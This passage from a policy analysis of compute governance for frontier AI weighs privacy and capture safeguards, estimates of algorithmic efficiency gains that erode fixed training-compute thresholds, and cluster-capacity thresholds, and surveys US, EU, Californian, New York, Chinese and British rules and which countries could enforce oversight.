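| Harm | High threshold | Metadata instead of content | Independent review | Sunset clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure of private data | Greatly | Greatly | Partly | Slightly |
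| Leaks of trade secrets | Slightly | Partly | Slightly | Slightly |
| Use against critics or rivals | Slightly | Slightly | Partly | Partly |
| Protection of large firms | Partly | Slightly | Partly | Partly |

A high threshold protects ordinary users most. At the price and utilization assumed in the earlier training example, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $390 million to rent, far more than a hobbyist or a university lab could afford. A threshold at that level would also spare most start-ups the paperwork. But it would not protect the few companies above it, the ones a government would most want to pressure. It would also apply to smaller companies over time as computing gets cheaper. If a dollar continues to buy twice as much computing every two to two and a half years, the same run would cost between $12 million and $24 million after a decade.

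Sastry and colleagues therefore want officials to review thresholds at least once a year. Raising the thresholds exempts small companies from oversight but could also exempt dangerous models that can now be trained with less compute. The law would need to specify which concern takes priority. Otherwise, officials could keep expanding their reach by leaving the thresholds unchanged.

Under a metadata rule, officials would see billing records but not the customer's code, training data or conversations. This answers most of the privacy objection. It protects trade secrets less well, because billing records can reveal the size and timing of a training run, which a developer may want to hide. Leaving the records with cloud providers, as Heim and colleagues suggest, would reduce this risk. Until confidential computing can reliably prove compliance without revealing anything else, companies will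 have to trust the government's computer security.

Independent review is the best protection against political abuse. Sastry and colleagues suggest court appeals, internal inspectors, whistleblower protections and public reports. A company that was wrongly refused a license could then make officials defend the decision before a judge. Appeals need to be quick, because a developer that wins after a year may already have lost its customers. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing of weights should include free speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. It would make sense to include the same protections in licenses to train, since a model can't be published if nobody is allowed to train it.

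Courts are less useful against capture, because a rule can be legal and still favor the biggest firms. Public consultation may not help much if those firms can afford the most lawyers. Sastry and colleagues also propose placing consumer advocates within the regulator, who could at least object before a rule took effect. The safest protection against capture is to give the regulator fewer powers that companies would want to influence. An established company that wants to keep competitors out would gain little from influencing a regulator that only receives reports of training runs, but it could gain billions if the regulator can refuse permission for them.

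A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. This suits compute oversight, since even Heim expects it to become less useful over time, and supporters would have to show that the rules still work. But legislators often extend or remove expiry dates. Congress put them on 16 sections of the 2001 Patriot Act, which expanded government surveillance, and made 14 of those sections permanent in 2006. A sunset clause also doesn't prevent abuse before the law expires, and officials could keep the records they had already collected unless the law required deletion.

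## Whether training compute still indicates dangerous capability

Heim expects compute oversight to become less useful because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training compute. How soon this happens depends on how fast that compute requirement falls and how much of a model's capability still comes from its training run.

### Why more compute has meant more capability

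*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains how training compute relates to risk. As the scaling laws predict, more training compute lowers a model's prediction error, which tends to improve its performance on useful tasks. A more capable model can then do more harm, because people can misuse it for more dangerous purposes and will trust it with more important work. Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk because each of these relationships is imperfect. Some skills, for example, have worsened as models grew, and the harm a capable model does also depends on how many attackers there are and how well society has prepared.

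The link between training compute and capability has good support. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. It finds that capability rises roughly with the logarithm of training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount. Its central estimate is that ten times the compute with unchanged methods would cover a little over a third of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The benchmarks lean toward mathematics and reasoning, so the scale is only an indirect guide to whether a model could help somebody make a weapon.

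### How fast the compute requirement falls

Better methods and better data let a developer reach the same point on that scale with less compute. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, calculated that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving every 16 months. But *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that choosing an easier or harder accuracy target could change the estimated pace of progress by a factor of about ten.

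The best-known estimate for language models is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. It comes from a 2024 study in which Epoch AI researchers fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. The study covered only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by one of those researchers, gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. It also concedes that the statistical model treated all developers as equally efficient at any given time, which is clearly false.

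Ho and colleagues arrived at a sixfold yearly gain by a different method. They describe a model's capability as

C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is its training compute, k shows how much capability extra compute buys, and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, which gave an average of 0.168. They then found that b had risen by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The yearly saving in compute is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

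The weak point is k, which is estimated from twelve models across three generations of Meta's Llama. The saving is fourfold with k from the second generation and twentyfold with k from the third. Once Ho and colleagues allow for statistical error, the saving ranges from 1-fold to 50-fold.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher, the MIRI researcher who co-wrote the plan for an Off Switch, found much faster progress. For a range of scores on a public index of ten benchmarks, he tracked how the least compute any model had used to reach each score fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to the scores he considered most informative was about 60-fold. Rates for individual scores ranged from twofold to almost 30,000-fold, so neither figure is reliable. Scher's best guess is 20-fold a year,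 with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the sixfold estimate, objected that two inefficient models had inflated these results. Scher reran the numbers without them, the median stayed at 16, and Shah withdrew the claim. Shah still thinks the method overstates progress, partly because newer developers train their models to do well on benchmarks, but he agrees that threefold is too low for catching up. The two disagree much less than the headline figures suggest. Scher predicted that by late September 2026 someone would match the score of a DeepSeek model, which had used an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, with a twentieth of the compute. Shah predicted about a thirteenth.

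The estimates differ largely because they measure different things. Scher measured how little compute a developer needs to repeat what another has already done. He included models that had learned from stronger ones, while Ho and colleagues tried to exclude them. The threefold figure leaves out everything that happens after pre-training. Scher's catch-up rates are more useful to officials who want to know when an obscure company could copy today's best model. The slower estimates are more useful for judging how much improved methods add to the leading developers' work.

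Small developers may also gain less than any of these averages suggest. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested important inventions one at a time on small models. They could account for less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency at that size, whereas the 2024 study had estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. Most of the difference seems to come from inventions that save more compute as training grows. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 8 times as efficient as its predecessor at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. If this is right, better methods have helped companies with enormous clusters much more than groups with a few dozen chips. But Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate from tiny models, and they did not test better data, which Epoch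 AI's author suspects is the main source of progress.

That author's best guess is tenfold a year for all stages of training combined, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. Anyone drafting a rule has to plan for this whole range.

### What this does to a fixed threshold

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today. The table shows what it would take in two years, assuming the same chips, utilization and rental price as in the earlier training example.

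| Yearly efficiency gain | Training compute needed | H100s for a 90-day run | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | $390 million |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 3,600 | $43 million |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 900 | $11 million |
| 16-fold | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 125 | $1.5 million |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP | 9 | $110,000 |

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover the capability only in the first row. A threshold of 10^25, which the European Union uses, would still just cover it at the threefold rate. The compute needed for the capability would fall below that threshold after about 15 months at the sixfold rate, and after less than seven months at the 60-fold rate. The last row warrants some skepticism because it assumes that the fastest estimate holds for two years and applies to very small runs, which Gundlach and colleagues give reason to doubt.

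The leading developers will also advance. Training compute for notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so the largest run in two years might use 16 times as much compute as today's largest. Each FLOP will yield more capability too. At the sixfold rate, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP two years from now would be as capable as one trained with 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP today. A fixed threshold therefore corresponds to a higher level of capability each year.

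Heim and Koessler would let regulators lower a threshold as training becomes more efficient, or raise it if the models above it turn out to be harmless. As in Toner's argument about nonproliferation, the choice depends on which danger the threshold is meant to address. A single threshold can't both keep a fixed capability from terrorists and follow the leading projects. For the first purpose, it would have to fall sixfold a year in the middle case, and would soon cover companies that can spend only $11 million. For the second, it could rise with the largest training runs.

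### What a training total leaves out

Developers can also improve a model after the training that a threshold measures. One way is to use more compute at inference, by letting the model reason at length or try a problem many times. If a model succeeds at a hacking task in 5% of attempts, 60 independent attempts give it a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts work well for hacking because the attacker can see whether a break-in worked, but less well for designing a pathogen, where checking each attempt would take laboratory work.

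*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the developer compensated with more compute at inference. These figures are illustrative. The extra inference would not cost enough to deter many attackers. Scher cites a study in which each successful software exploit cost about $24 in model use.

Reinforcement learning raises the question of whether regulators should count compute used after pre-training. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training, because later adjustments usually took about 1% as much compute and outside developers made them so often that measuring each one would be impractical. That advice is now less sound. Some newer models, such as xAI's Grok 4, used a lot of compute after pre-training, and early reasoning models did as well on science and mathematics tests as older models with about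 ten times the compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that researchers disagree on whether to count this later compute.

According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), computers also need to exchange fewer updates during reinforcement learning than during pre-training. A developer could therefore spread reinforcement learning over several sites more easily, which would make it harder to detect.

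Distillation from a stronger model can save more compute than either. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of the training compute. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that a company could use a large model to train a nearly equal one below the European threshold, though the EU's rules allow officials to classify a model as high-impact on other grounds. Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it mainly spreads existing capabilities. Officials who watch the largest training runs would still tend to learn of a new danger first, but they might have little time before copies trained with less compute appeared.

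Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available capabilities are at most a few months behind the frontier. This lag is the time until an open-weight model, which anyone can download, matches a closed model's score. It doesn't show how much compute the second developer used. If the lag is four months, a requirement of 10^26 FLOP would fall only to 7 × 10^25 in that time at the rate of threefold a year, 5.5 × 10^25 at sixfold, and 2.6 × 10^25 even at 60-fold. A developer who catches up so quickly has therefore probably trained on a large scale too, and could be caught by a compute threshold in any country that applied one. But people who download the model don't need to do a training run.

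### Hooker's critique and the defense of a first filter

Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI developer Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in July 2024. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) called existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 rather than some other number, and she argued that none could, because researchers are poor at predicting which abilities appear at which scale. For example, the separate US threshold for biological models was 10^23, but at least one model had already used six times that much compute without any obvious increase in danger.

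Hooker also gave examples of small models beating large ones. Cohere's Aya 23, with 8 billion weights, easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best small models' average score rose from 39% to 77% in two years. These examples are weaker evidence than they look because they compare models by number of weights, while training compute also depends on the amount of training data. A small model trained on far more text may have taken as much compute as a large one.

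Her objections to measurement are harder to answer. Some models consist of many specialized parts, only a few of which work on any one question, and the rules did not specify whether to count them all. Many products pass a request through several models, each of which might fall below the threshold. A developer could avoid the lower threshold for biological models by keeping biological data to just under half of the training data. Two models trained with the same amount of compute would also count as equally risky, even if only one had received safety training.

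Heim and Koessler, who updated their paper the following month, accept that compute is a crude measure but think Hooker misjudged its purpose. They want to use compute as an "initial filter" to pick out models for closer examination, and then to base the precautions a developer must take on test results. The EU similarly requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their risks. User numbers help officials decide which platforms to examine, though they don't show that a platform is harmful.

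Compute suits this purpose because developers can calculate it, and cloud providers can check it, before there is a finished model to test. Heim and Koessler add that most AI rules, such as those on discrimination or copyright, should not depend on compute.

If a filter flags a harmless model, the developer mostly loses the cost of some tests, but a dangerous model that it misses may receive no scrutiny. Hooker's points about inference and distillation matter most here because they describe how a capable model can stay below the compute threshold. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that the best language models have consistently been those with the most training compute, so new dangers will probably appear in such models first. This is a good reason to use the filter to find new dangers, but it doesn't help catch later models that pose the same dangers with less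 training compute.

Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* also objects that a threshold rewards developers for finding ways to use less compute. This effect is probably small, because a company facing a $390 million bill already has a strong reason to economize, and avoiding a report to the government adds little to it.

Hooker proposed replacing fixed compute thresholds with one that adjusts each year to cover a set share of new models, and combining compute with other measures in a risk index. A moving threshold would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but it could exempt a model just because newer ones used more compute, even if that model could still help someone build a weapon. Heim and Koessler also favor regular updates and additional measures, so the two sides disagree less about remedies than their language suggests.

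Later writers have mostly tried to repair compute thresholds. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, support them as a simple, if imprecise, way to select models. They identify four ways around them: fine-tuning an existing model, reusing its parts, enlarging it, and spending more compute on inference. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* argues that the EU's threshold may no longer capture what makes reasoning models capable, unless officials read "training" very broadly.

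Ansari keeps the threshold as a preliminary screen and wants further controls on models in use. He examined 20 such controls and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial use. The controls work best when the company running the model cooperates. None was adequate against a capable state running a model on its own equipment, and a user who retrains an open-weight model can remove controls built into it. These controls also threaten privacy more than a threshold does, because some involve monitoring individual questions and answers.

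### How long the window stays open

In his 2023 interview, Heim described compute governance as a way to gain time. According to the interview's published summary, it would be a decade or two before a home computer could train a dangerous model, and leading developers might extend this slightly by keeping their best algorithms secret.

The newer estimates suggest that window is short. One H100 running for a year at the utilization assumed earlier performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. For a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today, a year on one H100 would be enough in about eight years at the threefold rate, five at the sixfold rate, and a little over two at the 60-fold rate. Faster chips would shorten these periods, but the estimates could be much too short if Gundlach and colleagues are right that small training runs miss most of the gains.

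Heim also argued that the leading developers' compute had been growing faster than the compute needed for any given capability was falling. The largest projects could therefore stay well ahead of what a hobbyist could build, and the state could keep monitoring them after it had lost control of older capabilities. The premise still holds if compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency improves threefold, but not if efficiency improves sixfold. Even then, the companies with the most compute would not necessarily lose their lead, because they would benefit from better methods too.

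### Counting clusters instead of training runs

A regulator could avoid some of these problems by overseeing a cluster's total capacity. Officials wouldn't have to decide where a training run begins or which stages count, because reinforcement learning, distillation and inference all use chips. Capacity also limits how many copies of a model someone can run at once, which matters more now that companies deploy models as agents. An owner with 100,000 chips can run far more agents than an owner with 100 chips and the same weights.

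*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four specify compute thresholds, and three of those limit both training runs and clusters. One of the three would start regulating clusters at 16 H100s, another at 10^17 operations per second (roughly 100 H100s), and the third at 10^18 (roughly 1,000 H100s). The 2023 US order's threshold for clusters was much higher, at about 100,000 H100s, and would not have covered the 32,000-chip cluster in the first row of the table.

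Better methods weaken cluster thresholds too. In the sixfold case, a developer would need only 900 chips after two years and would fall below a threshold of 1,000. A patient developer could also use half as many chips for twice as long. Egan and Heim's running total of each customer's compute accounts for slower training, because it keeps growing however long the customer takes. Officials who only want to know which customers could train or widely deploy a dangerous model also have less need to tell training from inference.

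Capacity is therefore the better basis for deciding whom to watch, at least while dangerous models still require hundreds of chips. It works poorly for deciding when to test a model, because the largest companies are always above any cluster threshold. A large new training run is still a useful signal that one of their models needs testing, as is a big round of reinforcement learning or a jump in test scores. The main drawback of a low threshold is the number of people it affects. A threshold of 16 H100s, the number in two ordinary AI servers, would cover university laboratories and small companies that have no plans to train anything dangerous.

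## What governments have adopted, and what they can enforce

Governments have mostly written laws about the total compute used to train a model, though cluster capacity may be a better basis for deciding whom to watch. The main exception was the United States, which for less than 15 months required the owners of large clusters to report them. The frontier AI laws that Europe, California and New York have since adopted use compute to decide which developers have duties, but none requires cluster owners to report anything.

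### The American reporting duty, 2023 to 2025

Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) imposed the reporting duties described earlier on both developers and cluster owners. Developers also had to report planned runs and who held their model weights. An owner had to report a large cluster even if it only rented the machines to others.

On 26 January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to the developers it had identified. In September it proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports (Federal Register, 2024). BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It put the total paperwork at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15.

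Each quarter, a company would email BIS about any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A training run could end before BIS received the answers. If a company decided on 20 April to begin a 90-day run on 1 May, it would have missed the 15 April deadline, and its first notice would be due on 15 July. Even if BIS sent its questions that day, the answers might not arrive until 14 August, two weeks after the run had ended.

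The proposal fixed some weaknesses in the original order. It counted reinforcement learning and other later stages as training. It also dropped the requirement that a cluster's machines be in a single data center, so a developer could not avoid reporting by linking two sites. But it raised the required connection speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have exempted clusters with slower links.

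BIS justified the reports under the Defense Production Act, an unusual basis for a safety measure because the law is meant to ensure that American industry can supply the military. Officials would use the answers partly to decide whether they needed "to stimulate development" of powerful models, so they might welcome a very large training run. The proposal gave BIS no power to refuse or stop a training run, and it set no penalty of its own. The Defense Production Act allows up to a year in prison for willfully withholding information, but the maximum fine is only $10,000.

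President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Executive order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* lists the reporting requirements among the provisions that ended. A further order, in the Federal Register (2025), directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one. The revocation left the four-month-old BIS proposal without the order it was meant to carry out. Companies' answers to the 2024 survey are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the government learned anything useful from them.

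### The proposed checks on cloud customers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency With Respect to Significant* (2024), a rule proposed that January, would have introduced a Know-Your-Customer scheme for cloud providers. It combined measures ordered by two presidents. On 19 January 2021, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign cloud customers, because foreign hackers were renting American servers and moving on before investigators could trace them. Biden's 2023 order added a reporting requirement for foreign customers who trained large AI models.

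A provider would have had 15 days to report such a training run after the transaction, or after learning of it. The report would include the customer's name, address, owners, payment details and internet addresses. It would also give the run's estimated compute, its start and end dates, the type of chip, and how the customer protected its model weights. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have to send the same information to their American supplier, which would have to cut off any reseller that persistently failed to comply.

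The rule also covered less obvious deals. If an American cloud company invested in a foreign developer and paid partly in computing credits, it would have to report the deal when it had reason to believe the developer would use those credits to train a large enough model.

BIS left the exact technical threshold for later. Until it set one, the 2023 order's default applied, and a report was required only if both the run and the cluster exceeded the order's thresholds. The 20,000-chip rental in the earlier example would have met neither condition. A rental by an American customer would not have triggered a report at any size, whereas Egan and Heim's scheme would check domestic customers too.

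The penalties were much heavier than those in the state AI laws. The maximum civil penalty was the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. For the $240 million rental in the earlier example, the fine could have reached $480 million if the run had been large enough to report. Willful violations could also bring up to 20 years in prison.

Privacy and technology policy groups objected. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024) argued that the Stored Communications Act requires officials to get a subpoena, court order or warrant before obtaining such customer records. It also warned that hackers would target the identity data that providers collected. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, supported the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American servers but expected the proposed measures to be ineffective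 (*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, 2024). When BIS consulted on the idea in 2021, some respondents predicted that skilled hackers would evade the identity checks, and others predicted that foreign customers would move to foreign providers.

These objections are stronger for ordinary accounts than for large training runs. Renting a few servers under a false name is much easier than renting tens of thousands of chips that way. BIS could have addressed much of the privacy problem by limiting the rule to customers renting that many chips, but the rule would then have done little about the hackers who prompted Trump's order.

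In a copy from March 2025, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. Revoking Biden's order removed the basis for the AI training reports but left Trump's 2021 order on identity checks in place. Some similar checks have since become conditions for exporting chips. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that companies seeking to sell H200-class chips to China under a January 2026 rule must certify, among other things, that they have customer checks and safeguards on remote access. Those conditions don't apply to customers who rent clusters located in the United States.

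### The European Union's threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. In the 20,000-chip example, the training run would pass 10^25 FLOP on day 15, so the notice would be due on day 29 at the latest.

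A developer can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risks despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that does. The developers of designated models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. They must also record the compute, time and energy used in training, and give this record to the Commission on request.

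Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, order a developer to withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with annual sales of $50 billion could therefore be fined up to $1.5 billion.

The Act covers any developer that offers its models in the EU, wherever it trains them. This is a strength, because Europe can regulate a model trained in Texas without any power over the data center. But the Act largely excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it probably would not have covered the unreleased OpenAI model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

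### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

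New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Its main duties apply to developers above the same compute and revenue thresholds, who must publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires a developer to list its clusters or obtain approval for a training run. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine would add about a quarter of one percent to the $390 million cost of renting chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

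| Measure | Compute threshold | Who reports | What they report | Maximum civil penalty | Watches clusters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP, or a cluster at 10^20 FLOP per second | Developers and cluster owners | Training plans, security and tests; cluster location and size | None in the order | Yes, until January 2025 |
| US cloud KYC proposal | 10^26 FLOP on a cluster at 10^20 FLOP per second, by default | Cloud providers, on foreign customers | Customer's identity; size and dates of the run | $250,000 or twice the transaction | Only some rented use |
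| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Developers selling in the EU | Notice of large models, serious incidents, and records on request | 3% of turnover or €15 million | No |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Developers | Model reports, incidents and, for large developers, safety plans | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Large developers | Safety plans and incidents | $1 million, then $3 million | No |

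### China and Britain

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, depend on how a company uses a model. A company offering a chatbot to the Chinese public may have to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm, however much compute it used. The rules don't cover models that aren't offered to the public. The draft export controls described earlier include a compute threshold, but they apply to what leaves the country.

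The Chinese government probably knows more about domestic clusters than these rules suggest. Several of the country's big data center operators, such as China Mobile and China Telecom, are state-owned, so officials can ask them for information without passing a law. Outsiders can't tell how often they do. A foreign government negotiating a slowdown could not rely on this information unless China agreed to share it and let someone check it.

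Britain has no law that requires developers to report training runs. Its AI Security Institute tests leading models by agreement with their developers. A cybersecurity bill that the government introduced in November 2025 would regulate data centers with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, 1 megawatt could power about 770 H100s. The bill is meant to keep essential services running. Officials would learn from it where the large data centers are and when incidents occur, but not what models are being trained there.

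### What officials can see today

Governments have some information about clusters, but they collected most of it for other purposes. American officials' export records mostly describe chips that have left the country. The June 2026 order on frontier models did not bring back the duty to report domestic clusters.

Europe's energy rules require something closer to a register. Since 2024, the owners and operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment (enough power for about 385 H100s) have had to report to an EU database each year. The reports cover each site's location, owner, operator, installed computing power, and energy and water use. Sites that exclusively serve defense or civil protection are exempt.

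The public version contains only combined totals, but an AI regulator with access to the individual reports could use them to find sites worth investigating. If a data center that had always drawn 5 megawatts reported 40, officials could ask what the owner had installed. But the reports don't separate AI chips from ordinary servers or name the customers, and an annual figure could arrive long after a 90-day training run had ended. Still, energy reporting may be the easiest way to start a register, because owners already measure their energy use and pay bills based on it. Officials would mainly need to add a question about the number and type of AI chips.

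### Staff, money and enforcement

BIS received about $191 million from Congress for fiscal year 2024, less than the cost of renting 20,000 H100s for three months in the earlier example. That money has to cover licensing and investigations for all controlled exports, from machine tools to aircraft parts. A few more investigators could make a real difference to chip smuggling cases, which require people to trace shipments through several countries.

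Domestic cluster reports would take much less work to collect. If 15 companies reported every quarter, BIS would receive 60 notices a year, which a small team could read. Checking them would be harder, because staff would have to visit sites, compare chip purchases with reported capacity, and know enough about training to notice an implausible answer. The cloud KYC rule would have needed even more people, because it covered providers of every size and their foreign customers, most of whom have nothing to do with frontier AI.

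The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff. Far fewer of them examine frontier models, because the office also handles research, industrial policy and international work. The Commission can bring in outside experts to evaluate a model, and a scientific panel of up to 60 members can warn the Commission about dangerous models. This helps with the shortage of technical skills, but outside experts can't order a company to do anything.

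There is little enforcement to judge so far. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models are only a few months old, and New York's law has not yet taken effect. American investigators have brought chip smuggling cases, including the Super Micro case described earlier. These cases show that investigators can act when chips go missing, but they provide little evidence of how well investigators would supervise a company that owns its chips legally.

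An early test for the Commission may be whether it demands training records from a developer that has not notified it of a large model. The companies that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP are mostly well known, and outside researchers publish estimates of their training compute. If the Commission only reads what developers choose to send, its power to fine them will matter much less.

### Which countries could act at all

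A government normally has power over buildings on its own territory, under the territorial principle. It can also regulate its own citizens and companies abroad, under the nationality principle. Different countries can therefore have authority over the same data center. If Microsoft runs a data center in Sweden, Sweden can inspect the building and the United States can give orders to Microsoft.

Few countries have much AI compute to inspect. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins examined where six of the largest American and Chinese cloud companies offered AI chips in October 2023. They counted "cloud regions", each a group of connected data centers in one area. Only 39 countries had any, and nine of those had none with the Nvidia chips in the study. China had 27 regions with these chips and the United States had 22, but of the nine regions offering H100s, then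 the most powerful, eight were in the United States and one was in the Netherlands.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues called countries with chips suited to training the "Compute North", and those whose older chips were better for running finished models the "Compute South". Countries with no AI chips from these providers were "Compute Deserts". The census is now three years old. It left out private clusters and Google's own chips, and counted a region with a few hundred chips the same as one with tens of thousands. Their interviewees thought American regions had more chips of any given type, so a full count would probably have made the American lead look larger.

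A country doesn't necessarily control the data centers it hosts. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected information on 775 data center projects outside the United States, with a total of $360 billion in existing and planned investment.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
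| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Company from the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

The remaining projects had operators from other countries and accounted for almost none of the investment. Richardson and colleagues used investment as a rough substitute for computing capacity, relied on public reports up to autumn 2024, and probably missed many Chinese projects. The large share with no identified operator also makes the American figure uncertain. Where the researchers could identify an operator, American companies accounted for 75% of investment.

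They also cite an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is inside the United States. If American companies run 48% of the rest, then American law could apply to about 76% of the total (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). The calculation combines a measure of capacity with a measure of money, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. Still, it suggests that the United States could monitor most of the world's compute without another government's permission.

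Host countries have less freedom. If a government in West Africa wants to know who is using a data center that a Chinese company runs in its capital, it can send inspectors, demand records as a condition of the operating license or, as a last resort, cut off the power. But the billing records may be on servers in China, and the company could threaten to leave. If no other operator could run the site, the government would have to choose between oversight and keeping the data center. Richardson and colleagues found eight countries where Chinese companies accounted for all the investment they could link to an American or Chinese operator, and 26 where American companies did.

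A host government has more leverage if it sets conditions before construction, when the company still needs land, permits and electricity. It could require the operator to keep customer records in the country and admit inspectors. If several neighboring countries adopted the same conditions, companies would find it harder to play one country off against another. A locally owned operator would also help, although it would still depend on American chips and be subject to any conditions attached to them.

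The EU instead regulates access to its market. In the 2023 census it had 11 of the 101 cloud regions with AI chips and only one with H100s, so a law limited to European data centers would have missed most frontier training. The AI Act avoids this problem because developers want European customers. Small countries can't easily do the same, since a developer that disliked the rules could stop selling there at little cost.

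### Unpopular, or waiting for an event?

The record could mean that governments don't want to monitor compute clusters. The United States had a policy to do so and dropped it. Its know-your-customer proposal for cloud providers appeared in January 2024 and had not become law when AGORA recorded its status 14 months later. Legislators in Europe and three American states all chose to regulate frontier AI by placing duties on developers.

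The White House has also openly opposed licensing. Trump's June 2026 order specifies that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that a White House economic official pushed for that wording, while others in the discussions wanted the order's pre-release testing to be mandatory. The clause covers the development and release of models, so it doesn't prevent the government from requiring a register of computing clusters. But an administration that resists mandatory testing of a few models seems unlikely to introduce one.

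Supporters of compute oversight could answer that governments often wait for a disaster before they regulate. The attack on Hugging Face is an early test of this claim because it was serious and public and involved one of the best-known developers. In the following three months, California passed laws on AI auditors and the White House signed a voluntary accord with six companies, but neither created a duty to report clusters.

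That doesn't refute the supporters, because governments seem to respond to the particular failure they have just seen. The obvious failures were inside OpenAI and gave politicians little reason to think about computing clusters. Chip smuggling, by contrast, has led Congress to consider mandatory location checks and Nvidia to track some of its customers' chips.

Governments accept intrusive rules about compute more readily when the target is foreign. Trump ordered identity checks on foreign cloud customers in 2021, and his second administration made customer checks a condition of selling advanced chips to China. Officials still disagree about how far rules on foreign customers should go. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule on global chip exports without giving a reason (BusinessToday, *US withdraws proposed rule on global AI chip exports*, 2026). A former official told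 Freifeld (2026) that the withdrawal probably reflected differing views within the administration.

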